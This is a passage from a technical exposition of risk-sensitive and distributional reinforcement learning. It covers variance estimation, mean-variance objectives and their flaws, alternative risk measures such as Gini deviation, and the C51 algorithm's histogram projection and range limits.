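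Sherstan and colleagues distinguish the variance of the corrected return, which shows how noisy learning will be, from the variance that the new policy would produce, which matters for risk. They give a different weighting for estimating the second variance. In their tests, the direct and second-moment methods estimated it equally well.

### The direct method against the second moment

The two methods would agree if the agent knew V exactly, but while it is still learning they react very differently to mistakes in V. In the coin-flip process, the true mean is 1 and the true variance is 0.33. If the agent holds a wrong mean fixed and learns the variance from unlimited data, it gets these results:

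| Mean the agent uses | Variance from the second moment | Variance from the direct method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | −0.16 | 0.36 |

When the estimated mean is wrong, the second-moment method subtracts the square of that wrong value, so its variance estimate has a large error that may be positive or negative. The direct method's estimate is slightly too high, because a wrong mean makes the temporal-difference errors larger on average.

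The direct method has less noise here even when the estimated mean is correct. When all the estimates are correct, the target for M is 2.33 after a reward of 1 and 0.33 after a reward of 0, so M keeps fluctuating, while the target for σ² is 0.33 after either reward.

Sherstan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with one table entry per state. They estimated the variance of the *λ-return*, a learning target that replaces part of the later rewards with the agent's estimates. The parameter λ, which is unrelated to the penalty weight in the mean-variance objective, sets how much of the later rewards the target keeps. At λ = 1 the target is the ordinary return, and at λ = 0 it is the one-step target of temporal-difference learning. The discount in the variance equation becomes γ²λ².

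Their first test was a chain of four states in which every move earns a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. They used λ = 0.9, started all estimates at zero and averaged 30 runs:

- With a step size of 0.001 for both the mean and the variance, the two methods behaved alike.
- With 0.01 for the mean and 0.001 for the variance, the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. The second-moment estimate first dropped well below zero, because M lagged behind the square of the mean.
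- With 0.001 for the mean and 0.01 for the variance, both methods overshot, the second-moment method by more.

In another test on the chain, the agent started with the true means and did not update them. The second-moment estimates were still noisier.

To test the effect of wrong means, they used a more complex process, added random errors to the true means and kept them fixed for 120 runs of 80,000 steps. Averaged over the runs, the second-moment estimates were closer to the truth, while the direct estimates tended to be too high. But the second-moment estimates varied so much between runs that their total squared error was larger. This can happen because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in an average over many agents, as the table above shows, but each agent still has its own error.

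These results favour the direct method, but the processes tested were small. Sherstan and colleagues expect a bigger advantage where returns are large, as in a helicopter simulator that penalises a crash by a million points. That is plausible if the large returns are predictable, because a predictable reward adds to M but not to δ². But a rare crash produces a δ of about a million, which the direct method also has to square.

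λ should be 1 when measuring risk. In the coin-flip process, the variance of the λ-return is 0.33 at λ = 1, 0.31 at λ = 0.9 and 0.25 at λ = 0. At lower values of λ, the agent measures the noise in its learning target, which leaves out some of the risk in the outcome. With the direct method at λ = 1, table estimates of the variance also stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative and the step size is at most 1, but estimates that use features can still become negative.

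### How much experience is enough

Convergence proofs do not say how long an agent has to learn. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, gives a number of transitions that suffices to learn both the mean and the variance to within ε at every state, with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

ϱH⁵ / (με²) + h

H is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1. μ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in its least-visited state. ϱ is an upper limit on the correction ratio ρ, and equals 1 if the agent learns about the policy it is following. The last term, h, is the longest average time to get from one state to another when the process runs backwards. It accounts for the time the agent needs to forget its initial estimates.

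The result applies to the second-moment method with a table entry for each state, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The agent learns from one continuous run, in which it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent knows both policies and the limit ϱ, and the data-collecting policy sometimes takes every action that the other policy takes.
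- The step sizes follow a set schedule that depends on μ, and ε is at most 1.

The agent also has to clip its variance estimates to between 0 and H²/4, the largest possible variance for a return between 0 and H.

Peng's guarantee for the mean alone has H³ in place of H⁵, and Peng proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better across the class of problems studied. At γ = 0.99, H² is 10,000, so when the last term is small, the guarantee for the variance requires 10,000 times as many transitions as the guarantee for the mean. In practice, an agent may learn the variance much faster than its guarantee implies.

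The extra factor arises largely because variance is measured in squared units. A mean can be as large as H, so an error of e in the mean can change its square by about 2He. To know the variance to within ε, the agent must therefore know the mean to within roughly ε/H, and the number of transitions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. A tolerance of 1 is also much stricter for a variance that can reach 2,500 than for a mean of at most 100. If the permitted error is a fixed fraction of each quantity's range, the main terms in Peng's two formulas both grow only in proportion to H.

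This also helps to reconcile Peng's result with a later one. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning the full return distribution with linear features is "no more difficult than learning its expectation". The variance can be computed from that distribution, but a small error in the distribution, in units of return, can become up to about 2H times as large when the returns are squared. An agent therefore needs a much more accurate distribution to estimate the variance to within a fixed ε than to estimate the mean to within ε.

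### Uses besides risk

The variance can also help an agent learn the mean faster. A λ near 1 relies on real rewards, which are noisy. A λ near 0 relies on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. White and White choose λ for the next state so as to minimise the expected squared error of the learning target, on the assumption that all later steps will use λ = 1. This gives

λ = error² / (variance + error²)

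where the error is the difference between the true mean return from the next state and the agent's estimate of it. If the variance is 9 and the agent's estimate is off by 3, λ is 0.5. Once the error has fallen to 1, λ is 0.1.

The agent does not know the true mean, so a second learner has to estimate it. White and White tested the rule on rings of 10, 25 and 50 states, with 100 runs for each setting. The rule did best when they supplied exact moments. It usually did worse with learned moments but still worked well across the tests, while each fixed λ did well in some and badly in others. When they made two states look identical to the agent, so that no estimate could be right for both, the rule gave those states a higher λ.

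*META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (Zhao, 2020) takes a similar approach. Additional learners estimate how the learning targets are distributed, and the agent uses these estimates to adjust λ for each state. This aims to reduce the total error of the targets instead of the error at one step.

Mathematicians also use the variance equation in proofs. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses it to bound the amount of data needed to find a good policy, and Peng uses it for the result on the mean. A single temporal-difference error δ can be as large as H, so a simple bound on the discounted sum of δ² over a run is about H³/2. By the variance equation, the average of this sum equals the variance of the return, which is at most H²/4. Large errors therefore cannot occur at every step,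 and the agent needs less data than the simple bound would imply.

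## Training an agent to avoid variance

An agent that estimates the variance of its return can also try to keep it low. The usual way is to maximise the mean-variance objective, which is the mean return minus λ times the variance of the return:

score = E[Z] − λ Var[Z]

The agent maximises the mean as usual when λ = 0, and with a larger λ it accepts a lower mean to reduce the variance.

### A planner for inspecting objects in orbit

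*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) trains a planner for a spacecraft that inspects debris and satellites in low Earth orbit. Each simulated mission has five targets. The spacecraft starts at one and has 25 days to visit the other four, which is usually not enough time to reach them all. The planner picks the next target after each inspection, and the mission ends when no remaining target is within reach.

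Every target has a value between 1 and 4, and a routine inspection always earns that value. Some targets are in a high-risk state, for example because they are tumbling. Inspecting one of these earns its value plus 2.5 with probability 85%, and loses 8 points with probability 15%.

For a target with a value of 2.5, a high-risk inspection therefore yields 5 or −8. Its mean is 3.05, which is 0.55 more than a routine inspection yields, but its variance is about 21.5. At λ = 0.3, the high-risk inspection scores 3.05 − 0.3 × 21.5 = −3.4, while a routine inspection scores 2.5.

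For each possible next target, a neural network outputs 200 estimated quantiles of the remaining return. The planner calculates the score from the mean and variance of these 200 numbers and picks the reachable target with the highest score. Abdin trained three planners at each of three values of λ and tested them all on the same 4,000 missions, along with a baseline that picks reachable targets at random.

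| Planner | Mean return | Variance | 10% quantile | Chance of a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

Abdin calls a negative return a mission loss. Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 cut the chance of a mission loss from 12.9% to 7.5% and improved the worst return in 12,000 test runs from −22.6 to −14.8. It also lowered the mean return by about a quarter.

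The penalty counts deviations on both sides of the mean, but it mainly prevented losses because only a failed high-risk inspection can produce a negative reward. In the example above, a success is 1.95 above the mean and a failure is 11.05 below it, so failures account for 85% of the variance.

The cautious planner also made fewer inspections, 2.52 per mission instead of 2.99. In this simulation, the fourth inspection is always high-risk, and the planner must inspect any target within reach. But it can choose a route that leaves the last target out of reach, which may explain some of the difference.

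Abdin also calculated the highest possible mean return at each level of variance by working through every permitted order of visits. The learned planners achieved 94% to 96% of this maximum, but the calculated policies were more likely to make a loss. At a variance of 20.5, the calculated policy has a mean return of about 7.1 and a loss probability of 11.6%, compared with 6.66 and 7.5% for the learned planner at almost the same variance. Gaussians with these means and variances would have loss probabilities of about 6% and 7% respectively, which wrongly implies that the calculated policy is less likely to make a loss.

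The difference arises because the calculation minimises the variance over all 4,000 missions together. Part of that variance comes from some missions having more valuable targets than others, and a policy can reduce it by earning less on the valuable missions, without preventing any losses. The learned planner uses only the variance of the return from its current state, and most of that variance comes from high-risk inspections.

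### Penalising good luck

The objective gives gambles A and B the same score at every λ, so it does not distinguish a rare disaster from a rare windfall. A target that pays 1.1 with probability 85% and 14.1 with probability 15% has the same mean and variance as the high-risk inspection above, so it also scores −3.4 at λ = 0.3. An agent with this objective would prefer a certain payoff of 1 to this target, even though the target always pays more than 1.

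A gamble with equal chances of returning 0 or 10 shows the same problem. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so at λ = 0.3 its score is 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. A certain 0 has a score of 0, so the agent chooses it over the gamble, even though the gamble never returns less than 0.

The gamble *first-order stochastically dominates* the certain 0. One distribution dominates another in this sense if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to give an outcome above that threshold, and more likely for at least one. Equivalently, all its quantiles are at least as high and some are higher. The dominant option can still give the lower outcome on a particular run. A fair gamble on 0 or 10 dominates a fair gamble on 0 or 9, but if a separate coin decides each one, the first can give 0 when the second gives 9. Anyone who prefers more to less should choose the dominant option, however much they dislike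 risk.

No positive λ avoids the problem. A fair gamble on 0 or h scores below zero whenever h is greater than 2/λ, which is about 6.7 at λ = 0.3. The agent's choice also depends on the units of reward. If a designer divides all rewards by 10 but keeps λ = 0.3, the gamble on 0 or 10 becomes a gamble on 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425, and the agent accepts it.

Over several steps, the same flaw can make an agent throw reward away. Suppose that a coin flip first gives the agent 0 or 10, and the agent may then take one more point for free. At λ = 0.3:

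- If it always takes the point, the return is 1 or 11, and the score is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5.
- If it takes the point only after a 0, the return is 1 or 10, and the score is 5.5 − 6.1 = −0.6.

The policy that refuses a free point after a lucky flip gets the higher score. More generally, adding a little reward to a run lowers the score if the run's return is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At λ = 0.3, that threshold is only 1.7 points.

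*Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) cites a proof that, when the objective penalises variance in an undiscounted task with nonnegative rewards, an optimal policy must minimise its expected further reward once it has collected more than a certain amount. The paper describes this as a conceptual flaw of the objective.

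Abdin's planner does not behave this way because it scores only the return still to come and does not observe the reward already collected. For the same reason, it does not maximise the mean-variance objective for the whole mission.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

For a fixed policy, the variance obeys a Bellman equation and is easy to compute, but finding the policy with the best score is much harder. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last step because a higher mean at a later state always raises the mean at earlier ones. The mean-variance objective lacks this property. In the coin-flip example, taking the free point improves the score measured from the second step, because it adds 1 to the mean and nothing to the variance. But taking it after a 10 worsens the score measured from the start.

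The cause is the squared mean in Var[Z] = E[Z²] − (E[Z])². Each run contributes separately to E[Z²], which is an average over runs, but a run's effect on (E[Z])² depends on the other runs. The right choice after a 10 therefore depends on what the agent would have done after a 0, and on the reward it has already received.

In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) studied how to maximise the mean total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping its variance below a limit. They proved that computing such a policy is NP-hard for some classes of policy or problem and strongly NP-hard for others. An NP-hard problem has no algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. They also gave exact and approximate algorithms whose running time is polynomial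 in the values of the numbers, rather than in how many digits the numbers have.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed that a policy can do better by randomising its actions or by remembering its history. For example, an agent may have to choose between a certain 0 and a fair gamble on 0 or 4, while keeping the variance of its return to at most 3. The gamble has a variance of 4, so an agent that may not randomise has to take the 0. An agent that randomises can take the gamble half the time, which gives it 4 with probability 1/4, for a mean of 1 and a variance of exactly 3.

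These proofs concern a limit on the variance over a finite number of steps. For the penalised score, Baier and colleagues cite a separate result on undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. Deciding whether the best possible score exceeds a given number is EXPTIME-hard in these tasks, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP. These tasks do have an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs only finite memory.

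Hardness results describe the worst case, and some related problems are easy. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) shows how to find, in polynomial time, the policy with the least variance among those with the highest mean. These policies have the same mean, so the squared mean doesn't affect the choice. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (2026) gives exact variance formulas and a convergent algorithm for control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian disturbances. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that no earlier method could solve the general finite-horizon problem efficiently.

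### Policy gradients and the need for two samples

Most practical methods look for a good policy instead of the best one. A *policy gradient* method describes the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the score. For the mean return, this direction is

∇E[Z] = E[Zω]

Here ω is the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions in a run. Moving θ along ω makes those actions more likely. After each run, the agent can therefore multiply ω by the return and move θ in proportion to the result. Over many runs, these steps average out to the direction that increases the expected return.

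For the variance, the direction is

∇Var[Z] = E[Z²ω] − 2E[Z] × E[Zω]

The last term is a product of two averages. If the agent estimates both from the same run, it gets Z × Zω, whose average is E[Z²ω] rather than E[Z]E[Zω]. The whole estimate then averages to −E[Z²ω], which may have the wrong sign.

Suppose an agent chooses between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, and takes the gamble with probability q. The mean is always 1 and the variance is q, so the derivative of the variance with respect to q is 1. Here E[Z²ω] is 1 and E[Zω] is 0, so the correct formula gives 1 − 2 × 1 × 0 = 1. The one-run estimate averages 1 − 2 = −1, which has the wrong sign, so an agent that uses it to reduce variance will learn to take the gamble.

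*Double sampling* solves the problem by using two independent runs. The return of one estimates E[Z], and Zω from the other estimates E[Zω], so their product has the right average. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that this is easy when the agent can collect many complete runs, because it can split them into two groups.

Earlier methods avoided double sampling in other ways. In 2012, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor kept running estimates of the mean and variance and updated them faster than the policy. A 2018 method by Xie and colleagues adds a variable y. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so the mean-variance objective equals the largest value, over all y, of

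E[Z − λ(Z − y)²]

For a fixed y, this is an ordinary average over runs, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. The agent alternates between improving the policy and moving y towards the mean return.

Double sampling corrects the average of the estimates but does not make them less noisy. Because the formula contains Z², one run with a large return can dominate an update. Dividing all rewards by a constant is not a simple fix, because it also changes the balance between mean and variance and may change which policy is best.

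### Penalising variance in each reward

Some methods replace the variance of the return with the variance of the reward at a single step, R, picked at random from a run with earlier steps more likely under discounting. Bisi and colleagues proved in 2020 that this quantity limits the variance of the return:

Var[Z] ≤ Var[R] / (1 − γ)²

The replacement makes learning easier. In a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, the agent alternates between estimating its average reward y and training with an ordinary algorithm on the modified reward r − λr² + 2λry.

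But rewards can vary widely within a run even when every run has the same return. Luo and colleagues show this with a maze in which each move gives a reward of −1 and the safe route has no randomness. If a safe route has ten moves followed by a goal reward of 10, the variance of the per-step reward is 10. Raising the goal reward to 20 increases that variance to about 36.4, while the variance of the return stays at zero.

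The modified reward can also penalize the agent for reaching the goal. At λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 + 4y. Early in training, when the agent mostly wanders and loses 1 point per move, y is about −1. Reaching the goal is then worth −24, while another wasted move is worth −0.9. Luo and colleagues found that this kind of modification stopped their agents from reaching the goal.

### Gini deviation and semi-variance

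Luo and colleagues propose *Gini deviation* as a replacement for variance. It is half the average distance between two independent returns from the same policy:

Gini deviation = ½ E|Z₁ − Z₂|

The Gini deviation is half the average distance between two independent returns, and variance is half the average squared distance. Doubling all rewards doubles both the mean and the Gini deviation, so the units of reward no longer affect which policy is best. For the fair gamble on 0 or 10, the two returns differ by 10 half the time, so the Gini deviation is 2.5. With λ = 0.3, the gamble scores 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, and the agent accepts it.

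Luo and colleagues also write the Gini deviation as a weighted average of quantiles and use that form to derive its policy gradient. The mean minus λ times the Gini deviation then gives the α-quantile a weight of 1 − λ(2α − 1), so low quantiles get the most weight. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, and a dominant option never scores lower than the one it dominates. If λ is above 1, improving a policy's best outcomes can lower its score, as it can with a variance penalty.

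*Semi-variance* squares deviations from the mean, as variance does, but counts only returns below the mean. Baier and colleagues prove that penalising it can still make an optimal agent minimise its further reward after a good start, whatever the value of λ. Extra reward in a good run raises the mean, which puts the bad runs further below it. The fair gamble on 0 or 10 has a semi-variance of 12.5 and scores 1.25 at λ = 0.3. If the prize rises to 11, the score falls to 0.96.

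They find two penalties that avoid this. One is the average absolute distance from the mean, with λ at most ½ so that a higher mean never adds more to the penalty than to the score. The other penalises returns below a threshold that stays fixed when the mean rises. This penalty is also easier to optimise, since the best policy needs no randomness.

### A comparison of nine measures

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine penalties. The table lists them and adds the value of each for gambles A and B.

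| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gini deviation | half the average distance between two returns | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Mean deviation | average distance from the mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean-median deviation | average distance from the median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
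| Inter-quantile range | 90% quantile minus 10% quantile | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-variance | variance, counting only returns below the mean | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Semi-standard deviation | square root of the semi-variance | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| CVaR deviation | mean minus CVaR, here at α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the last three distinguish A from B. The others give the same value to any gamble and its mirror image.

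The comparison used four environments, each with a region where the rewards are noisy. A risk-averse agent should learn to stay out of it:

- In a 6 × 6 maze, the shortest route crosses a square with a random reward that averages −1, the same as an ordinary move.
- In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft gets an extra random reward with a standard deviation of 100 if it lands on the right half of the ground.
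- In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole, and its rewards become noisy if it moves more than slightly to the right.
- In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot can run in either direction, and one direction leads to noisy rewards.

CVaR deviation and Gini deviation worked most consistently. In LunarLander, agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semi-standard deviation landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for standard deviation or mean-median deviation. Variance and semi-variance did worst. Their gradient estimates were much noisier in the maze, and agents trained with them failed to learn a reasonable policy in InvertedPendulum and HalfCheetah.

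This is good evidence that variance is awkward to use, but the choice of λ put it at a disadvantage. In LunarLander, the researchers tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 for every measure and used 0.4 for variance and 0.6 for Gini deviation. The noise on the right has a variance of 10,000 and a Gini deviation of about 56, so the penalties for always landing there were 4,000 and 34 points. With λ at 0.4 for variance, an agent can score better by failing predictably than by landing well with some variation. A λ of about 0.003 for variance would have made the two penalties comparable.

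The experiments also provide little evidence about which measure best protects against bad outcomes. The noise was symmetric in all of them except one version of the maze, which had a long tail of low rewards. The variability never came mainly from rare good outcomes, so measures that penalise unusually good outcomes could still produce the desired behaviour.

### Doing without a second critic

Many variance-penalised agents use one critic to predict the return's mean and another to predict its variance. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, argue that the second critic is unnecessary. It doubles the number of predictors to train, and its errors can worsen the agent's choice of actions.

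They make a similar case against learning the whole return distribution. They argue that if a designer wants a single cautious policy with one adjustable setting, a variance penalty typically needs less data and a simpler representation. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since none of their experiments included an agent that learns a distribution.

The method computes its penalty from the ordinary critic's estimates. One version tracks how much each estimate has varied around its running average during training, which requires three extra numbers per state and action. The other trains ten extra copies of the critic, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much their estimates differ.

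Both quantities are stand-ins for the variance of the return. Disagreement between copies mainly reflects a shortage of data, as Panda and colleagues acknowledge, and it can vanish while the returns remain random. Their proof that learning converges requires only that the penalty stay within fixed limits, so it would also hold for a penalty unrelated to risk and does not guarantee a low variance.

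In a 12 × 12 grid with a patch of noisy rewards, the first version nevertheless cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to 500 with little change in the mean. Panda and colleagues then tested it on a simulation of superconducting wire production, built from 58,240 factory measurements. They added noise that grows when the heater settings approach their limits or change abruptly. In the results below, β is the weight of the penalty, and each row covers 400 runs.

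| β | Mean return | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues recommend β = 0.01, which reduces the standard deviation by 63%. The worst tenth of runs improves by only 1.78 points, or 3.5%. These runs move about 4 points closer to the mean, but the mean falls by more than 2 points. At β = 0.001, the standard deviation falls by a quarter, but the worst tenth does not improve.

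They regard β = 1 as too strong a penalty because the standard deviation rises again. Yet it has the best average in the worst tenth of runs and the highest mean of the four penalised settings. The worst tenth contains only 40 of the 400 runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a manufacturer who cares mainly about bad runs would have reason to prefer β = 1, even though another setting has a lower standard deviation.

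## C51: learning a histogram of returns

The mean and variance do not determine the shape of the return distribution, so some agents learn an approximation of the whole distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, the algorithm that made this approach standard. For each state and action, C51 learns the probabilities of 51 fixed return values, like a histogram with 51 bars.

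Before C51, Sobel had studied the variance of returns, Chung and Sobel had analysed the distribution of discounted returns in 1987, and Morimura and colleagues had published two methods for learning that distribution in 2010, intended for risk-sensitive agents. Bellemare and colleagues argued that the distribution is worth learning even for an agent that only maximises the mean return.

### The distributional Bellman equation

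The ordinary Bellman equation relates mean returns. Without the averages, it becomes an equation for the returns themselves:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, A′ is the policy's next action, and =ᴰ means both sides have the same distribution. On the right-hand side, the reward, the next state and action, and the return from then on are all random. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

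The *distributional Bellman operator* turns this equation into an update. For every state and action, it replaces the current estimate of the return distribution with the distribution of R + γZ(S′, A′), computed from the current estimates.

In the coin-flip process described earlier, each reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance and γ = ½. Suppose the first guess is that the return is always 0. The first update halves this guess and adds a coin flip, so the return is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. The second update halves these values and adds another flip, which gives 0, ½, 1 and 1½ with probability ¼ each. A third update gives eight equally likely values, from 0 to 1¾ in steps of ¼. With more updates, the distribution approaches the true one, which is uniform between 0 and 2.

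### Wasserstein distance and convergence

Whether the guesses get closer to the truth depends on how we measure distance. The *Wasserstein distance* compares two distributions quantile by quantile and averages the gaps:

W(U, V) = average of |F_U⁻¹(u) − F_V⁻¹(u)| over all u from 0 to 1

Here F_U⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of U. A more general version averages the p-th power of the gaps and then takes the p-th root. Gambles A and B, which have the same mean and variance, differ by 1 at every quantile, so their Wasserstein distance is 1.

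For a fixed policy, the operator is a *contraction* in this distance. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d at every state and action, they differ by at most γd after an update. Adding the same reward to both returns leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and multiplying both by γ scales every gap by γ. Averaging over possible next states cannot make the distance larger than the largest distance at any one of them. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true return distributions from any starting guess.

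The table shows how far each guessed distribution is from the true one in the coin-flip process. The last column gives the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of returns.

| Updates | Equally likely returns | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
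| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 values | 0.001 | 1 |

The total variation distance never shrinks, because each guess puts all its probability on finitely many values, and a uniform distribution gives any such set a probability of zero. Total variation measures how much two distributions overlap, not how far apart their returns are. A guaranteed return of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 have no overlap, and they still have none if the 1 shrinks to 0.9 or 0.81. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, also ignores how far apart the returns are, so the operator is not a contraction in it either.

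A small Wasserstein distance gives only a weak guarantee about rare events. CVaR at level α averages the quantiles below α, so two distributions at distance d can differ in CVaR by as much as d/α. At α = 1%, two distributions at distance 0.1 can differ in CVaR by up to 10.

### When the policy is improving

The convergence result fails when the agent also improves its policy. Bellemare and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The first step leads to a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1.05 or −0.95 with equal probability. An agent that maximises the mean should choose the gamble, because its mean is 0.05.

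Suppose the agent underestimates the gamble, believing it pays 0.95 or −1.05. The Wasserstein distance from the truth is 0.1, but the estimated mean is −0.05, so the agent prefers the certain 0. After the next update, its estimate for the first step is a certain 0, although the true distribution under the best policy is 1.05 or −0.95. The distance grows from 0.1 to 1. The error in the mean falls from 0.1 to 0.05, which is why ordinary learning does not have this problem.

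The means still converge to their best possible values. If only one policy is optimal, the distributions eventually converge too. But if the gamble's true mean is 0, both choices are optimal, and some tie-breaking rules can make the estimated distribution switch forever between a certain 0 and a gamble on 1 or −1. An agent that needs to know its worst case would then see the estimate change between 0 and −1 with each update.

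### The algorithm

C51 is a version of DQN, a 2015 algorithm in which a neural network estimates the mean return of every action from the images on a game screen. C51's network instead outputs 51 probabilities for every action. They belong to evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10, so neighbouring values are 0.4 apart. The agent learns from a transition as follows:

1. It computes the mean of the histogram for every action in the next state, and selects the action with the highest mean.
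2. It takes that action's histogram and moves each return z to r + γz, where r is the observed reward.
3. It replaces any value above 10 with 10 and any value below −10 with −10.
4. The moved values usually lie between grid points, so it divides the probability of each one between its two neighbours on the grid, with more going to the nearer one.
5. It adjusts the network to bring the histogram for the original state and action closer to this target.

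The fourth step is the projection. Suppose the selected histogram gives a return of 0 with probability 0.1 and a return of 4 with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, so the two returns move to 1 and 4.96. The value 1 is halfway between 0.8 and 1.2, so 0.8 and 1.2 each get half of its probability. The value 4.96 is 0.16 above 4.8 and 0.24 below 5.2, so 4.8 gets 60% of its probability and 5.2 gets 40%.

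| Return on the grid | Probability in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 4.8 | 0.54 |
| 5.2 | 0.36 |

The mean of this target is 4.564, the same as the ordinary temporal-difference target, 1 + 0.99 × 3.6. The projection preserves the mean unless a value falls outside the range.

The fifth step minimises the *cross-entropy*:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

Here mᵢ is the target probability of the i-th return and pᵢ is the probability the network gives it. Each target reflects only one observed reward and next state, but training averages many targets through small adjustments, so the histogram comes to include the environment's randomness.

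The convergence theory is a reason to minimise the Wasserstein distance instead of the cross-entropy, but an agent that learns from single transitions cannot do this without bias. The cross-entropy does not depend on how far apart the returns are. If the target puts all its probability on 4.8, a prediction split equally between 4.8 and 5.2 has the same loss as one split equally between 4.8 and −10.

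C51 usually picks the action with the highest mean return and occasionally picks one at random to explore. It never uses the shape of the histogram to choose an action; Bellemare and colleagues left that for future work. Their implementation trained at about 75% of DQN's speed.

### Errors from the grid

Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) supplied much of the missing theory in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that adding the projection can break the contraction in Wasserstein distances with p above 1. The combined update is still a contraction in the Cramér distance, which is the square root of the total squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. They also proved that the algorithm converges when it stores a separate histogram for each state and action and mixes each target into the old histogram instead of taking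 a gradient step on the cross-entropy.

The limit only approximates the true distribution, but adding grid points brings it as close as desired in Cramér distance, as *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) explains. For the coin-flip process, the limit on C51's grid assigns probability 0.1 to each of the returns 0 and 2, and 0.2 to each of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The mean is correct, but the variance is 0.36 instead of 0.33.

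The error can be much larger when γ is close to 1. Dividing a value's probability between its neighbours on the grid adds up to 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance at every step. By the variance equation, with 0.04 in place of δ², the total can reach 0.04/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 2, so the histogram for a completely certain return can have a standard deviation of 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues noticed that their histograms often looked Gaussian even though the games were deterministic, and they suspected the grid was the cause. With 501 values over the same range, the limit on the added variance would be 100 times smaller.

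### Returns outside the range

The fixed range is a bigger problem for safety, because it hides how bad the worst outcomes are. The delivery robot's return from the start is 8 with probability 0.9 and −19 with probability 0.1. The lowest value in C51's range is −10, so its histogram would place the 0.1 probability at −10 instead of −19. The mean would be 6.2 instead of 5.3, and CVaR at α = 0.1 would be −10 instead of −19.

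The histogram would be the same whether the penalty for a fall were 10 points or 10,000. Raising the penalty from 20 to 100 makes an ordinary agent stay put, but it would have no effect on this agent.

A designer can widen the range, but the same number of grid points then has to cover it. With 51 values between −100 and 100, neighbouring returns are 4 apart. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) address this trade-off in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that returns may change greatly during training, so no single range suits all of it. Their agent learns both ends of the range, with one penalty for making it too wide and another for leaving probability outside it. On simulated control tasks, this mostly matched a fixed range and did better in several cases, especially with humanoid robots. Their histogram represents a single estimated value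 instead of the return distribution, but choosing its range involves the same trade-off.

### Flow models

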